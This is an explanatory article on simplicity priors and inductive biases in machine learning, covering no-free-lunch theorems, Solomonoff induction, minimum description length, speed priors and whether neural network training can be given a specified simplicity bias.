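# Simplicity priors and inductive biases in learned systems: can they be specified, or only encouraged?

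## What are an inductive bias and a simplicity prior?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. A simplicity prior is an inductive bias in the form of a probability distribution that, before any data arrive, gives simpler hypotheses more probability under a stated measure of simplicity. The idea goes back to Occam's razor, the maxim to choose the simplest explanation consistent with the facts, and Ray Solomonoff formalised it in the 1960s. The neural networks in today's AI systems also tend towards simple solutions, although their designers did not write a simplicity prior into them. How much control designers have over this tendency remains an open question.

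### Why data alone do not fix a generalisation

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function f takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner has seen only that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

Most people answer 0, because f(x) = x comes to mind first. But each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the three observations. For each value from 0 to 18, exactly 19^15 of these functions give that value for f(0). For example, the function that takes the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 matches all three observations and gives f(0) = 9.

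Restricting the learner to a small family of functions guards against overfitting, i.e. choosing a rule that matches accidents of the sample and then fails on new cases, because a small family is unlikely to fit the data by chance. But learning theory doesn't specify which small family contains the truth. The straight lines form a family of 361 members, but so do the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the rival. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't work as a general rule either, because it does badly on the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

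### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer separately proved the no-free-lunch theorem. They showed that, averaged equally over all possible problems, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other learner or better than guessing.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the no-free-lunch idea with a small example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of what has happened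 so far.

The weak spot is the uniform average, because counting all histories equally treats each new morning as a fair coin toss, whatever came before. Nothing can be learned in such a world, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) draws the same conclusion. Wolpert's defence was that users of an algorithm have to show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert himself needs to justify the uniform distribution and has not done so.

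There is also evidence that real datasets do not resemble uniform random draws. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) observe that almost every dataset drawn uniformly is incompressible noise. But for most of the real image and tabular datasets they tried, they could use trained networks to compress the labels to well below their raw size. The theorem therefore averages mostly over problems that almost nobody meets.

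A weaker statement survives the criticism. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it fails and another learner succeeds. So each such learner has an inductive bias, and its success depends on how well that bias fits the problems it is given. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this dependence in a formula where performance is an inner product, a measure of alignment, between two vectors indexed by all the possible target functions. Many standard methods make their bias explicit. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, they take two inputs, the data and a model that the user picks, and the model contains the bias.

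Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner cannot acquire its first bias from experience, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems. If all sequences count equally, a learner that has completely solved many problems can infer nothing about the next one. Experience can sharpen a bias, but the learner needs some preference before it can learn anything from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues use this argument to object to Goldblum and colleagues, whose case rests on which datasets have turned out to be compressible so far. The objection concerns the ultimate justification of a bias. The finding about real data still holds, and an engineer who is willing to assume that the world will stay regular can use it.

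### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Probability theory offers a way to state a bias openly. Let H be a hypothesis and D the data. Bayes' rule is

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data given the hypothesis. P(H|D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(D) is the same for all hypotheses and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

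A uniform prior over all functions reproduces the no-free-lunch result. In the example with 19 numbers, the three observations eliminate every function that disagrees with them and leave the others equally probable, so each possible value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. Ebtekar and colleagues retell this as a story about evolution. Each creature in a vast population is born with one fixed function and survives a day only if its function gives the right answer to that day's question. The initial population corresponds to the prior, and selection corresponds to Bayes' rule. If all functions are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. The survivors can do well only if functions like f(x) = x were more common from the start.

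### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

Favoring simple hypotheses requires a measure of simplicity. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, and it can be compressed to some fixed fraction of its length.

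The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x in a fixed programming language. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, and its value depends on the language. Few strings have programs much shorter than themselves. Goldblum and colleagues note that, among all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a program k or more bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 11 bits shorter.

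The Solomonoff prior turns program length into probability. Each program p of length ℓ(p) bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ(p), and the probability of a string x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The predicted probability that a particular digit comes next is M of the string with that digit added, divided by M of the string so far. The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a physical picture behind the weights, in which a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, is fed the results of fair coin tosses. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^−10, because all ten tosses must match its bits.

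Suppose two programs in some language fit the string 01010101. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. Both produce the data with certainty, so both have likelihood 1, and only the prior distinguishes them. It gives the short program 2^−10 and the long one 2^−30, a ratio of 2^20, or 1,048,576. Considering only these two programs, the odds are about a million to one that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1 instead, the short program's likelihood drops to zero and only the long one remains. This kind of prior gives every hypothesis some probability, but a longer program starts with less and so needs more evidence to overtake a shorter one.

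Solomonoff's scheme gives the long program a small weight instead of discarding it. This follows a second old idea, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces to Epicurus, that one should keep every theory that agrees with the observations. If a watch shows one o'clock, it may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch two hours slow. Both theories fit, though few people would believe them equally. Solomonoff's scheme keeps both and weights them by simplicity.

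Keeping every program also guarantees a limit on how much worse M can predict than any one of them. A predictor's total loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Because M includes each program's prediction multiplied by its weight, its total loss can exceed that of a 10-bit program by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. Ebtekar and colleagues base their case for the prior on bounds of this type. The critical chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) disputes that the result deserves the name "universal" and that it gives Occam's razor a foundation.

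### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle (MDL) expresses the same trade-off in bits. It chooses the hypothesis with the lowest two-part score

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to describe the data with the hypothesis in hand. Grünwald illustrates it with curves through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to describe but leaves large errors to spell out. A polynomial of very high degree leaves no errors and costs a great deal itself. The sum is lowest somewhere between them.

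Minimising this score is the same as finding the most probable hypothesis under a matching prior. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from Bayes' rule and take the negative logarithm of both sides:

−log2 P(H|D) = −log2 P(D|H) − log2 P(H) + log2 P(D).

The last term does not depend on H, so the hypothesis with the highest posterior minimizes −log2 P(D|H) − log2 P(H). The best code for an event of probability P uses about −log2 P bits, so −log2 P(D|H) is L(D|H). Setting P(H) = 2^−L(H) makes −log2 P(H) equal to L(H), and the sum becomes the two-part score, L(D|H) + L(H). If L(H) is K(H), the length of the shortest program for H, this prior gives each hypothesis the weight 2^−K(H).

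Adding a third hypothesis to the earlier example, "the digits are tosses of a fair coin", shows the balance. If this hypothesis takes 5 bits to state, describing the digits with it takes those 5 bits plus one more for every digit it fails to predict.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Score after 0101 | Score after 01010101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
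| 01 four times, then 1s | 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |

After four digits, the coin hypothesis leads by one bit, which means odds of two to one. After eight, the repeating program leads by three bits, or eight to one, so the additional data have justified a more complicated hypothesis.

MDL in this form picks a single hypothesis, while full Bayesian prediction averages over all of them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the two-part score takes the largest of the terms 2^−K(f) × P(D|f), while the Bayesian code takes their sum. The terms are positive, so their sum is at least as large as the largest term, and the Bayesian code is never longer than the two-part code, up to a constant. The two methods can also make different predictions. In an example from Vitányi and Li, a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and the first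 possibility has probability 2/3. The most probable hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, while the average over both gives 4/9.

They also caution that the fully idealised score, K(H) + K(D|H), which uses the shortest programs for both parts, agrees with Bayes' rule only if the data look random relative to the hypothesis. For example, under the fair-coin hypothesis, the probability formula gives ten thousand digits of 0101... a length of 10,000 bits, but a very short program can print them, so K(D|H) is much smaller.

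Because of the link between codes and probabilities, every prior corresponds to some code that gives the shortest descriptions to the hypotheses the prior favours. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" could stand for any preference unless the description language is stated. A claim that a learner favours simple hypotheses is therefore meaningful only when the reader knows how its author measures simplicity.

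### How training produces a network

Nothing so far involves a neural network. A network is a function with a large number of adjustable quantities, its weights. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation: which numbers the network multiplies by which weights, adds up and passes on, and through how many layers. Training begins from an initialisation, usually small random weights. The network computes its outputs for some training examples, and a loss function condenses the errors into one number. Gradient descent then finds, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little way in that direction:

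new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

Engineers often add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the loss. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes its purpose as finding a hypothesis that fits well while keeping complexity low. The most common regulariser, weight decay, penalises the sum of the squared weights.

A very small network shows how these ingredients determine generalisation. It has two inputs and two weights, and its output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2. Its only training example pairs the input (1, 1) with the correct output 2, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. For the new input (1, 0), the network outputs w1, which could be any number given the training data.

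Gradient descent still returns a solution. In this example, it always changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (1, 1), and the network outputs 1 for the new input. Starting from (3, 0), it reaches (2.5, −0.5), and the network outputs 2.5. The two runs use the same data, architecture, loss and algorithm. A small penalty on the squared weights would bring both runs close to (1, 1).

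### Training bias and learned prior

"The prior of a neural network" can mean either of two things. The training bias is the inductive bias of the process that produces the network, and it explains why training produced these weights rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It depends on the architecture, the initialisation, the loss function and the update algorithm. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) lists the last two among the sources of inductive bias. The learned prior is the expectations that the finished network brings to new problems. For example, a network trained on English text predicts "time" after "once upon a" because of what it learned from its data, which an untrained network of the same design lacks.

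A training process that favours simple rules can still produce a network that predicts less simple continuations. Suppose engineers train a network on many strings in which 01 appears four times and a run of 1s always follows. Given 01010101, the trained network predicts a 1, although the odds against that continuation were a million to one under the Solomonoff prior in the example above. The training bias may still have favoured simplicity throughout, because the simplest rule that fits the training strings includes the run of 1s.

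Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar distinction by judging simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. For an untrained model, that information may amount to common computing operations. For a pretrained model, it may also include the training data or the weights that summarise them. Goldblum and colleagues found that both untrained and pretrained language models prefer sequences of low complexity. Because the two kinds of model start with different information, these findings are evidence about two different preferences.

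The distinction matters in practice for current language models because they also learn from examples in the text they are reading, without any change to their weights. Some researchers have argued that this resembles Bayesian inference. If so, the model is using its learned prior. If engineers instead continue to train the model on new data, the training bias applies again, with the pretrained weights as the new initialisation.

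### Three meanings of "specifying" a bias

A designer can try to make a learner prefer simple hypotheses in several ways. The word "specify" covers all of them, though they offer very different degrees of control.

In the strictest sense, specifying a bias means writing down the distribution that the learner uses, as Bayesian statistics does. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how a prior distribution over parameter values represents existing beliefs, independent of the observed data. For the network with two weights, the designer might give each weight a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over all the pairs that add up to 2, and the average prediction for the input (1, 0) is 1, with a known spread around it. If the learner actually carries out this calculation, its bias is exactly the one the designer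 specified.

In a looser sense, designers can specify a prior by adding a penalty to the training objective. *A Structural Approach to the Design of Domain Specific Neural Network Architectures* (2023) shows why this can count as stating a prior. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the penalty ρ(f) plays the role of −log P(f) in Bayes' rule, so minimising loss plus penalty finds the most probable function under a prior proportional to e^−ρ(f). For weight decay, that prior is a normal distribution over the weights. The MDL argument is the same except for the base of the logarithm. The learner gets one best answer instead of an average, and only if the optimiser reaches the minimum. Absolute prohibitions would need an infinite penalty, so designers usually build them into the architecture.

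The loosest meaning is to choose ingredients that tend to produce the bias. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists the architecture, the training algorithm and the training data as places where a bias can enter. Adding rotated copies of the training pictures, for instance, pushes a network towards giving the same answer whatever the orientation. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) introduces inductive bias as something implicit in an architecture. In the small network, starting at (0, 0) gives the answer 1, which is the same as the normal prior's average and nearly the same as the penalty's answer, although the procedure uses neither a distribution nor a penalty. Starting at (3, 0) instead would remove the preference for small weights, but the training loss would still fall to zero. A designer can work this out on paper for a network with two weights, but for a large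 one has to depend on theorems about simplified cases and experiments on the trained network.

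## Why can a simplicity prior not simply be inserted into a trained network?

To specify a simplicity prior in the strict sense, a designer would have to write down the Solomonoff prior, or something close to it, and make a network follow it. Nobody can do this exactly. Some of the obstacles are established by theorems, so more hardware cannot remove them. Others come from the computation required or from how gradient descent works, and engineers can partly work around them.

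### Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable

We can't in general find K(x) by running every program and picking the shortest one that prints x, because some programs never stop. Suppose a 40-bit program has printed x, while a 25-bit program has been running for a week without printing anything. If the 25-bit program prints x tomorrow, K(x) is at most 25. If it runs forever, it has no bearing on K(x). Telling these cases apart in general requires solving the halting problem, which is to decide for any given program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

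A cleverer method could not compute K either. Suppose some program could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program would need only the code for K, a loop and the number one billion, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. But by definition, no program that short can print such a string.

Kolmogorov complexity can still be estimated from above. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the standard method of running all programs in parallel and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of the shortest program found can only decrease, and it eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when it has. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) concludes that Kolmogorov complexity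 has little practical value, because it cannot be used to predict how hard something will be to learn or to measure how well a system has learned it. That conclusion is fair for the exact quantity, but less so for the versions with a time limit.

### What a time limit recovers

The halting problem disappears if every program has to finish within a fixed time. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses a version of K that counts only programs that stay within a set number of steps and a set amount of memory. As the limits rise, its value falls towards K. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also discusses a measure by Leonid Levin that takes both length and running time into account. In its usual form, it adds the two:

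Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log2 t(p) over all programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) the number of steps it takes. A 10-bit program that runs for a million steps costs about 30 bits on this measure. A 20-bit program that needs only 32 steps costs 25, so it counts as simpler.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the same idea into the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He required the total probability of all strings that no program can compute within time t to be inversely proportional to t. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) worked out how well this prior and their own variant predict, and how long each takes to compute. Their variant gives each program the weight 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p), its Solomonoff weight divided by its running time. Schmidhuber's prior amounts to 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p),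 up to a constant factor, so it penalises length more heavily.

Both speed priors keep much of Solomonoff's predictive power. If a deterministic program generates a sequence in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length, a predictor based on either prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of that length. Filan and colleagues also proved a bound for their variant on sequences that involve chance, but left the question open for Schmidhuber's version.

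In the worst case, Filan and colleagues' methods take time exponential in the length of the string for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. They also proved that no method can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. If a fast program could compute the prior, another fast program could use it to generate a sequence in which every digit is the one the prior considered less likely. Predictions from the prior would then be wrong every time. This is a contradiction, because those predictions should make only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a fast program generates. Filan and colleagues note that the Solomonoff prior is similar, since it predicts all computable sequences but is not itself computable.

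*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a network can come close to the universal prior and still predict complex sources badly. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, roughly the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from one distribution with a code built for another. If the divergence is at most η, the predictor's total error on a source of complexity K can still be of the order of η × 2^K, because such a source contributes only about 2^−K of the universal prior and so has little effect on the average. Constant factors aside, even a divergence of a millionth of a bit gives no useful guarantee for sources more complex than about 20 bits. This is a worst case, and a trained network might do much better, but for reasons other than its closeness to the universal prior.

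Uncomputability alone is therefore a mild obstacle, because a time limit removes it, and what remains is the question of cost.

### Simplicity depends on the programming language

By the invariance theorem, the choice of programming language changes K(x) by no more than a constant. For any two universal languages A and B, i.e. languages in which one can write any program at all, there is a number c such that

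|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

Switching from language B to language A increases the complexity of a string x by at most a fixed amount, because a B program can run in A with an interpreter for B in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length for every x. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) takes this to mean that a string's complexity does not essentially depend on the choice of language. That is reasonable for very long strings, since an interpreter of 1,000 bits hardly matters next to a complexity of a billion bits.

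With little data, however, the constant can determine which program scores best. In the earlier table of two-part scores, the repeating program (10 bits) scored better than the fair coin (5 bits plus one per digit) after five digits. In another language, where repetition is awkward to express, the repeating program might take 1,010 bits and score better only after 1,005 digits. Given 500 digits of 0101..., a learner with this prior would still treat them as coin tosses. Both languages satisfy the theorem, which sets no upper limit on c and does not identify any language as the right one.

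The theorem guarantees that changing the language adds at most about c bits to the Solomonoff predictor's total loss, which becomes negligible per digit with enough data. A designer can still write down a simplicity prior by picking a familiar language such as Python and accepting the consequences. But the designer has to choose what counts as simple, and on small datasets this choice may matter more than the general preference for short programs.

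### Searching for short programs takes too long

A 100-bit program is only about as long as fourteen characters of plain text, but there are 2^100 binary strings of that length, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all, and ten more bits would raise this to about 41 million years.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the small amount of data such a search needs. Suppose that a program of 10 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 128, computes the correct rule. A learner tries programs in order of length and returns the first that fits about 570 examples. By the bound the paper uses, that program will, with 95% confidence, be wrong on at most 10% of new cases. But the learner may have to try about 1.2 × 10^21 programs to find it.

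Most of this computational difficulty comes from fitting the prior to data. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) constructed a single distribution that, in a certain sense, covers every process a computer can simulate within a given polynomial time. A computer can efficiently draw whole sequences from this distribution. But drawing continuations of a given beginning is hard if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which much of cryptography relies on. A learner that predicts from past data needs such continuations. Voitovych and colleagues found an algorithm that learns from whole sequences alone, but its running time grows exponentially with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is.

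Engineers can speed up the search by guiding it. Singhal and colleagues had a pretrained language model propose programs, ran each one, and kept the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. With 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule in tasks such as recognising prime numbers. Networks trained on the same examples by gradient descent often fitted them but failed on longer inputs. However, the method tries programs that the language model is likely to generate, so that model's learned prior replaces the preference for short programs, and the designer gives up control over the prior.

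The most serious practical obstacle so far is search time. A time limit removes the halting problem, and a designer can choose a language, but nobody knows a general way to find the shortest program quickly.

### A prior over weights is not a prior over functions

Training adjusts a network's weights instead of searching through programs. A designer could therefore try to put the prior on the weights, as weight decay does, but a preference among weights is different from a preference among functions.

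Suppose a network has one input x and two weights, w and v, and outputs v × ReLU(wx). ReLU, a common building block of networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. With (w, v) = (1, 1), the network computes ReLU(x). With (w, v) = (10, 0.1), it computes 0.1 × ReLU(10x), which is also ReLU(x). However, the sum of the squared weights is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 on each weight therefore gives the first setting about 2 × 10^21 times the probability density of the second, although both fit any data equally well.

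Multiplying w by any positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so infinitely many settings of the weights compute each function. The prior probability of a set of functions is the total probability of all the settings that produce them. In a network this small, we can work out which functions weight decay favours. For a function that rises with slope s, the setting with the smallest penalty has both weights equal to the square root of s, and its penalty is 2s. A slope of 1 therefore has a penalty of 2, while a slope of 0.123456789, which takes more digits to write down, has a penalty of about 0.25. Weight decay in this network favours gentle slopes, regardless of how long their descriptions are.

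A network's parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. This map turns a prior over weights into a prior over functions, but nobody can calculate the resulting prior exactly for a large network, so the designer must choose the prior over weights without knowing precisely which prior over functions it will produce.

Researchers in Bayesian deep learning, who put probability distributions on network weights, have tried to start from the functions that networks compute instead. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, described the functions they wanted with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose smoothness the user can set. They then adjusted the prior over weights until randomly drawn networks resembled draws from the Gaussian process, and reported large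 improvements in prediction over other priors. However, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, showed that a natural way of fitting networks under such a prior, minimising the KL divergence between distributions over functions, is ill-defined for a wide class of models. So designers can approximately choose some properties of the functions, such as smoothness. Program length is much harder to choose, because there is no comparable distribution that designers could sample from and condition on data with little computation.

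### Gradient descent works only from the present weights

A designer with the right penalty on functions would still need an optimiser that could use it. Gradient descent uses only the effects of small changes to the current weights, but the complexity K(f) of a function f depends on all the programs that compute f, most of which are unrelated to those weights. K(f) is also a whole number, so it changes only in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that suitable training objectives exist for transformers, but an optimiser still has to find their minimum.

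The two settings of the ReLU network compute the same function, but they can learn different things from further training. For a positive input, the slope of the function is w × v. The gradient for w is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to w, so a small training step changes the slope by an amount proportional to w² + v². This is the same sum as before, 2 for one network and 100.01 for the other. With the same new example and the same small step size, the second network's function changes about 50 times as much.

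Some functions with very short programs also seem too hard for gradient descent to learn. In a parity task, the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. A one-line program can compute this for any subset. Singhal and colleagues studied a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples. Their version changes one weight per step and rounds gradients to b bits. They proved that the number of fresh examples it needs grows at least in proportion to √N / 2^b, where N is the number of possible subsets. If the subset contains 10 out of 100 bits, N is about 17 trillion and √N is about 4 million.

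The restrictions in this proof matter because SGD can learn functions that gradient descent on averaged gradients cannot. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows this, and its negative results for SGD require additional constraints, such as more noise or a limit on how many weights change per step. So no theorem rules out learning parity with SGD on every possible network. For ordinary networks, the evidence still suggests that a function with a short program is not necessarily easy to learn.

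### Furman's hypothesis: training already searches for simple programs

These obstacles to inserting a simplicity prior would matter less if training already supplied one. Zach Furman defended the view that it does in his January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, which he presents as bringing together ideas that many researchers already share. He hypothesizes that deep learning works because it performs a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a computation built from small pieces, each of which depends on only a few inputs.

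Furman's clearest evidence comes from a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where the result starts again from 0 after 112. The network first memorised its training examples and answered new ones no better than chance. Long after it had fitted the training data, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rose to almost 100%. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them using trigonometric identities. In similar work on an image classifier, researchers found a neuron for cars that combined the outputs of neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. Furman also cites an experiment in which the same network generalised well from real image labels but only memorised random ones. A search for simple programs would explain this, because only the real labels follow rules that a short program can capture.

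The evidence makes the hypothesis plausible but does not show that it holds in general. Many kinds of simplicity bias would produce the same result in the random-label experiment, including some that have little to do with program length. Furman himself notes that weight decay drove the switch from memorising to calculating in the addition example, and that researchers can very rarely read a complete algorithm from the weights. He attributes this rarity to the limits of present tools. He may be right, but the main evidence still comes from a few unusually clear cases.

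Furman concedes two problems. One is how weights represent a program. Changing a single instruction can change everything a program does, whereas weights are continuous, so one can move gradually from a network that runs program A to one that runs program B without any point that marks the switch. A network's input-output behavior doesn't determine which program it runs either, since a complete table of sums and the trigonometric method give the same answers. Furman hopes that a solution will come from singular learning theory, which studies degeneracies, i.e. directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

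The other problem is explaining how the search could succeed. The optimiser would have to favour short programs although program length is not part of the loss, and it would have to do so quickly, when even the speed priors take exponential time in the worst case. Furman argues that the explanation probably lies in the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function it computes. The loss is a simple function of the network's outputs, and less successful methods use the same loss, so this map is the main thing that sets networks apart. He speculates that simpler programs may be steps towards more complicated ones, which would let gradient descent build up a solution in stages. He says he has identified where the explanation should be sought but has not found it.

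### Objections in the comments

One reader asked Furman why he speaks of programs when generalisation depends only on the function. All networks of a given architecture have the same number of weights, so they are equally long as programs, and "short program" seems to mean just "simple function". Furman replied that there is a level between the full network and the function it computes. A network with many inactive neurons runs a smaller "effective program" than its weight count suggests, and training depends on this program because gradient descent has no access to the alternatives. The ReLU example supports part of this reply by showing that training depends on more than the function. But without a definition of the effective program, no one can measure whether training makes it shorter.

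Another criticism was that training fails to find some functions that have short programs. A commenter described an experiment, from a paper they could no longer find, in which a network had to compute the parity of the answers to several simple questions about images. The network could learn this for only about 4 questions, but for up to 20 when it also received the individual answers during training. Furman agreed that parity is hard for SGD and gave pseudorandom functions as another example. Short programs can compute these functions, but their outputs look random to any fast test. If SGD could learn them in polynomial time, it would break modern cryptography. A Bayesian learner with unlimited time would find them, because some setting of the weights encodes them. Furman therefore accepts that SGD differs from Bayesian learning, but suggests that a Bayesian account may well explain most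 of SGD's behavior.

Solomonoff's prior gives a high probability to a pseudorandom function with a short program, but training has practically no chance of producing one. Training might still favor simple programs among those it can reach, but then the hypothesis is incomplete without an account of which programs are reachable.

One reader who agreed with Furman about the bias pointed out that changing the background language can make anything simple, and called the problem "radically tricky". Another argued that if networks had a universal preference for simplicity, the choice of architecture and training on altered copies of the data should matter less than they do. He suggested that either networks need some further bias or the additive constant in the invariance theorem matters more when the dataset is small. If the second explanation is right, choosing an architecture is a little like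 choosing a programming language, and a designer would have some influence over which functions count as simple but no formula for predicting it.

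## What happens when simplicity is written into the training objective?

A designer can add an approximate measure of simplicity to the training loss and use an optimiser to minimise the total. This can fail in two ways. In a scoring failure, the objective gives a wrong network a better score than the right one, so even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong network. In a search failure, the right network has the best score, but the optimiser does not reach it. An ordinary training run does not reveal which failure has happened, because both produce a network that generalises badly. Researchers have therefore studied small tasks for which they can write the right network by hand and compare its score with those of trained networks.

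In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed training a network with a fixed architecture to minimise its prediction error together with the number of bits needed to describe its weights. They argued that a weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it can be described in few bits. Engineers have since used related methods to shrink networks, but according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, these methods have not reliably improved generalisation.

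### What L1 and L2 penalties leave out

The common penalties measure the size of the weights. Weight decay, also called the L2 penalty, acts like a normal prior centred on zero, and a factor λ sets its strength. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, and it tends to set some weights to exactly zero, which removes connections.

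Neither penalty measures how much information a weight contains. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, point out that a single number below 1 can store any sequence of binary digits w1, w2, w3, ..., for example as the sum of (2wi + 1) / 4^i. The digits 1, 0, 1 become 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. In principle, a network could store its whole training set in one such weight and receive a smaller penalty than for a weight of 1. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find weights like these. In practice, they worry about milder cases, in which a network uses very specific weights to fit accidental patterns in the sample.

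As an alternative to the L2 penalty, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, penalize each weight by the number of bits needed to write it as a fraction. The sign takes one bit, and a whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, so that a reader of the code can tell where the number ends. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. They compare the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The L2 penalty is about 20 times as large for 0.1, but 0.1 is 1/10, which takes 13 bits, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes 57.

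### Evolving networks to minimise description length

This code was first used to train networks from scratch. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry some numbers from each step to the next. They scored each network by its MDL, the bits for the network plus the bits for the data given the network. The bits for the network describe the number of units, their connections and weights, and the function each unit applies, which takes from 0 bits for a linear unit to 8 for a step function.

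The score changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It repeatedly draws two networks from a population and replaces the worse-scoring one with a randomly altered copy of the other. An alteration can add or remove a unit or a connection, change a weight, or switch a unit to a different function. Most runs evolved 250 populations of 500 networks each for 25,000 generations.

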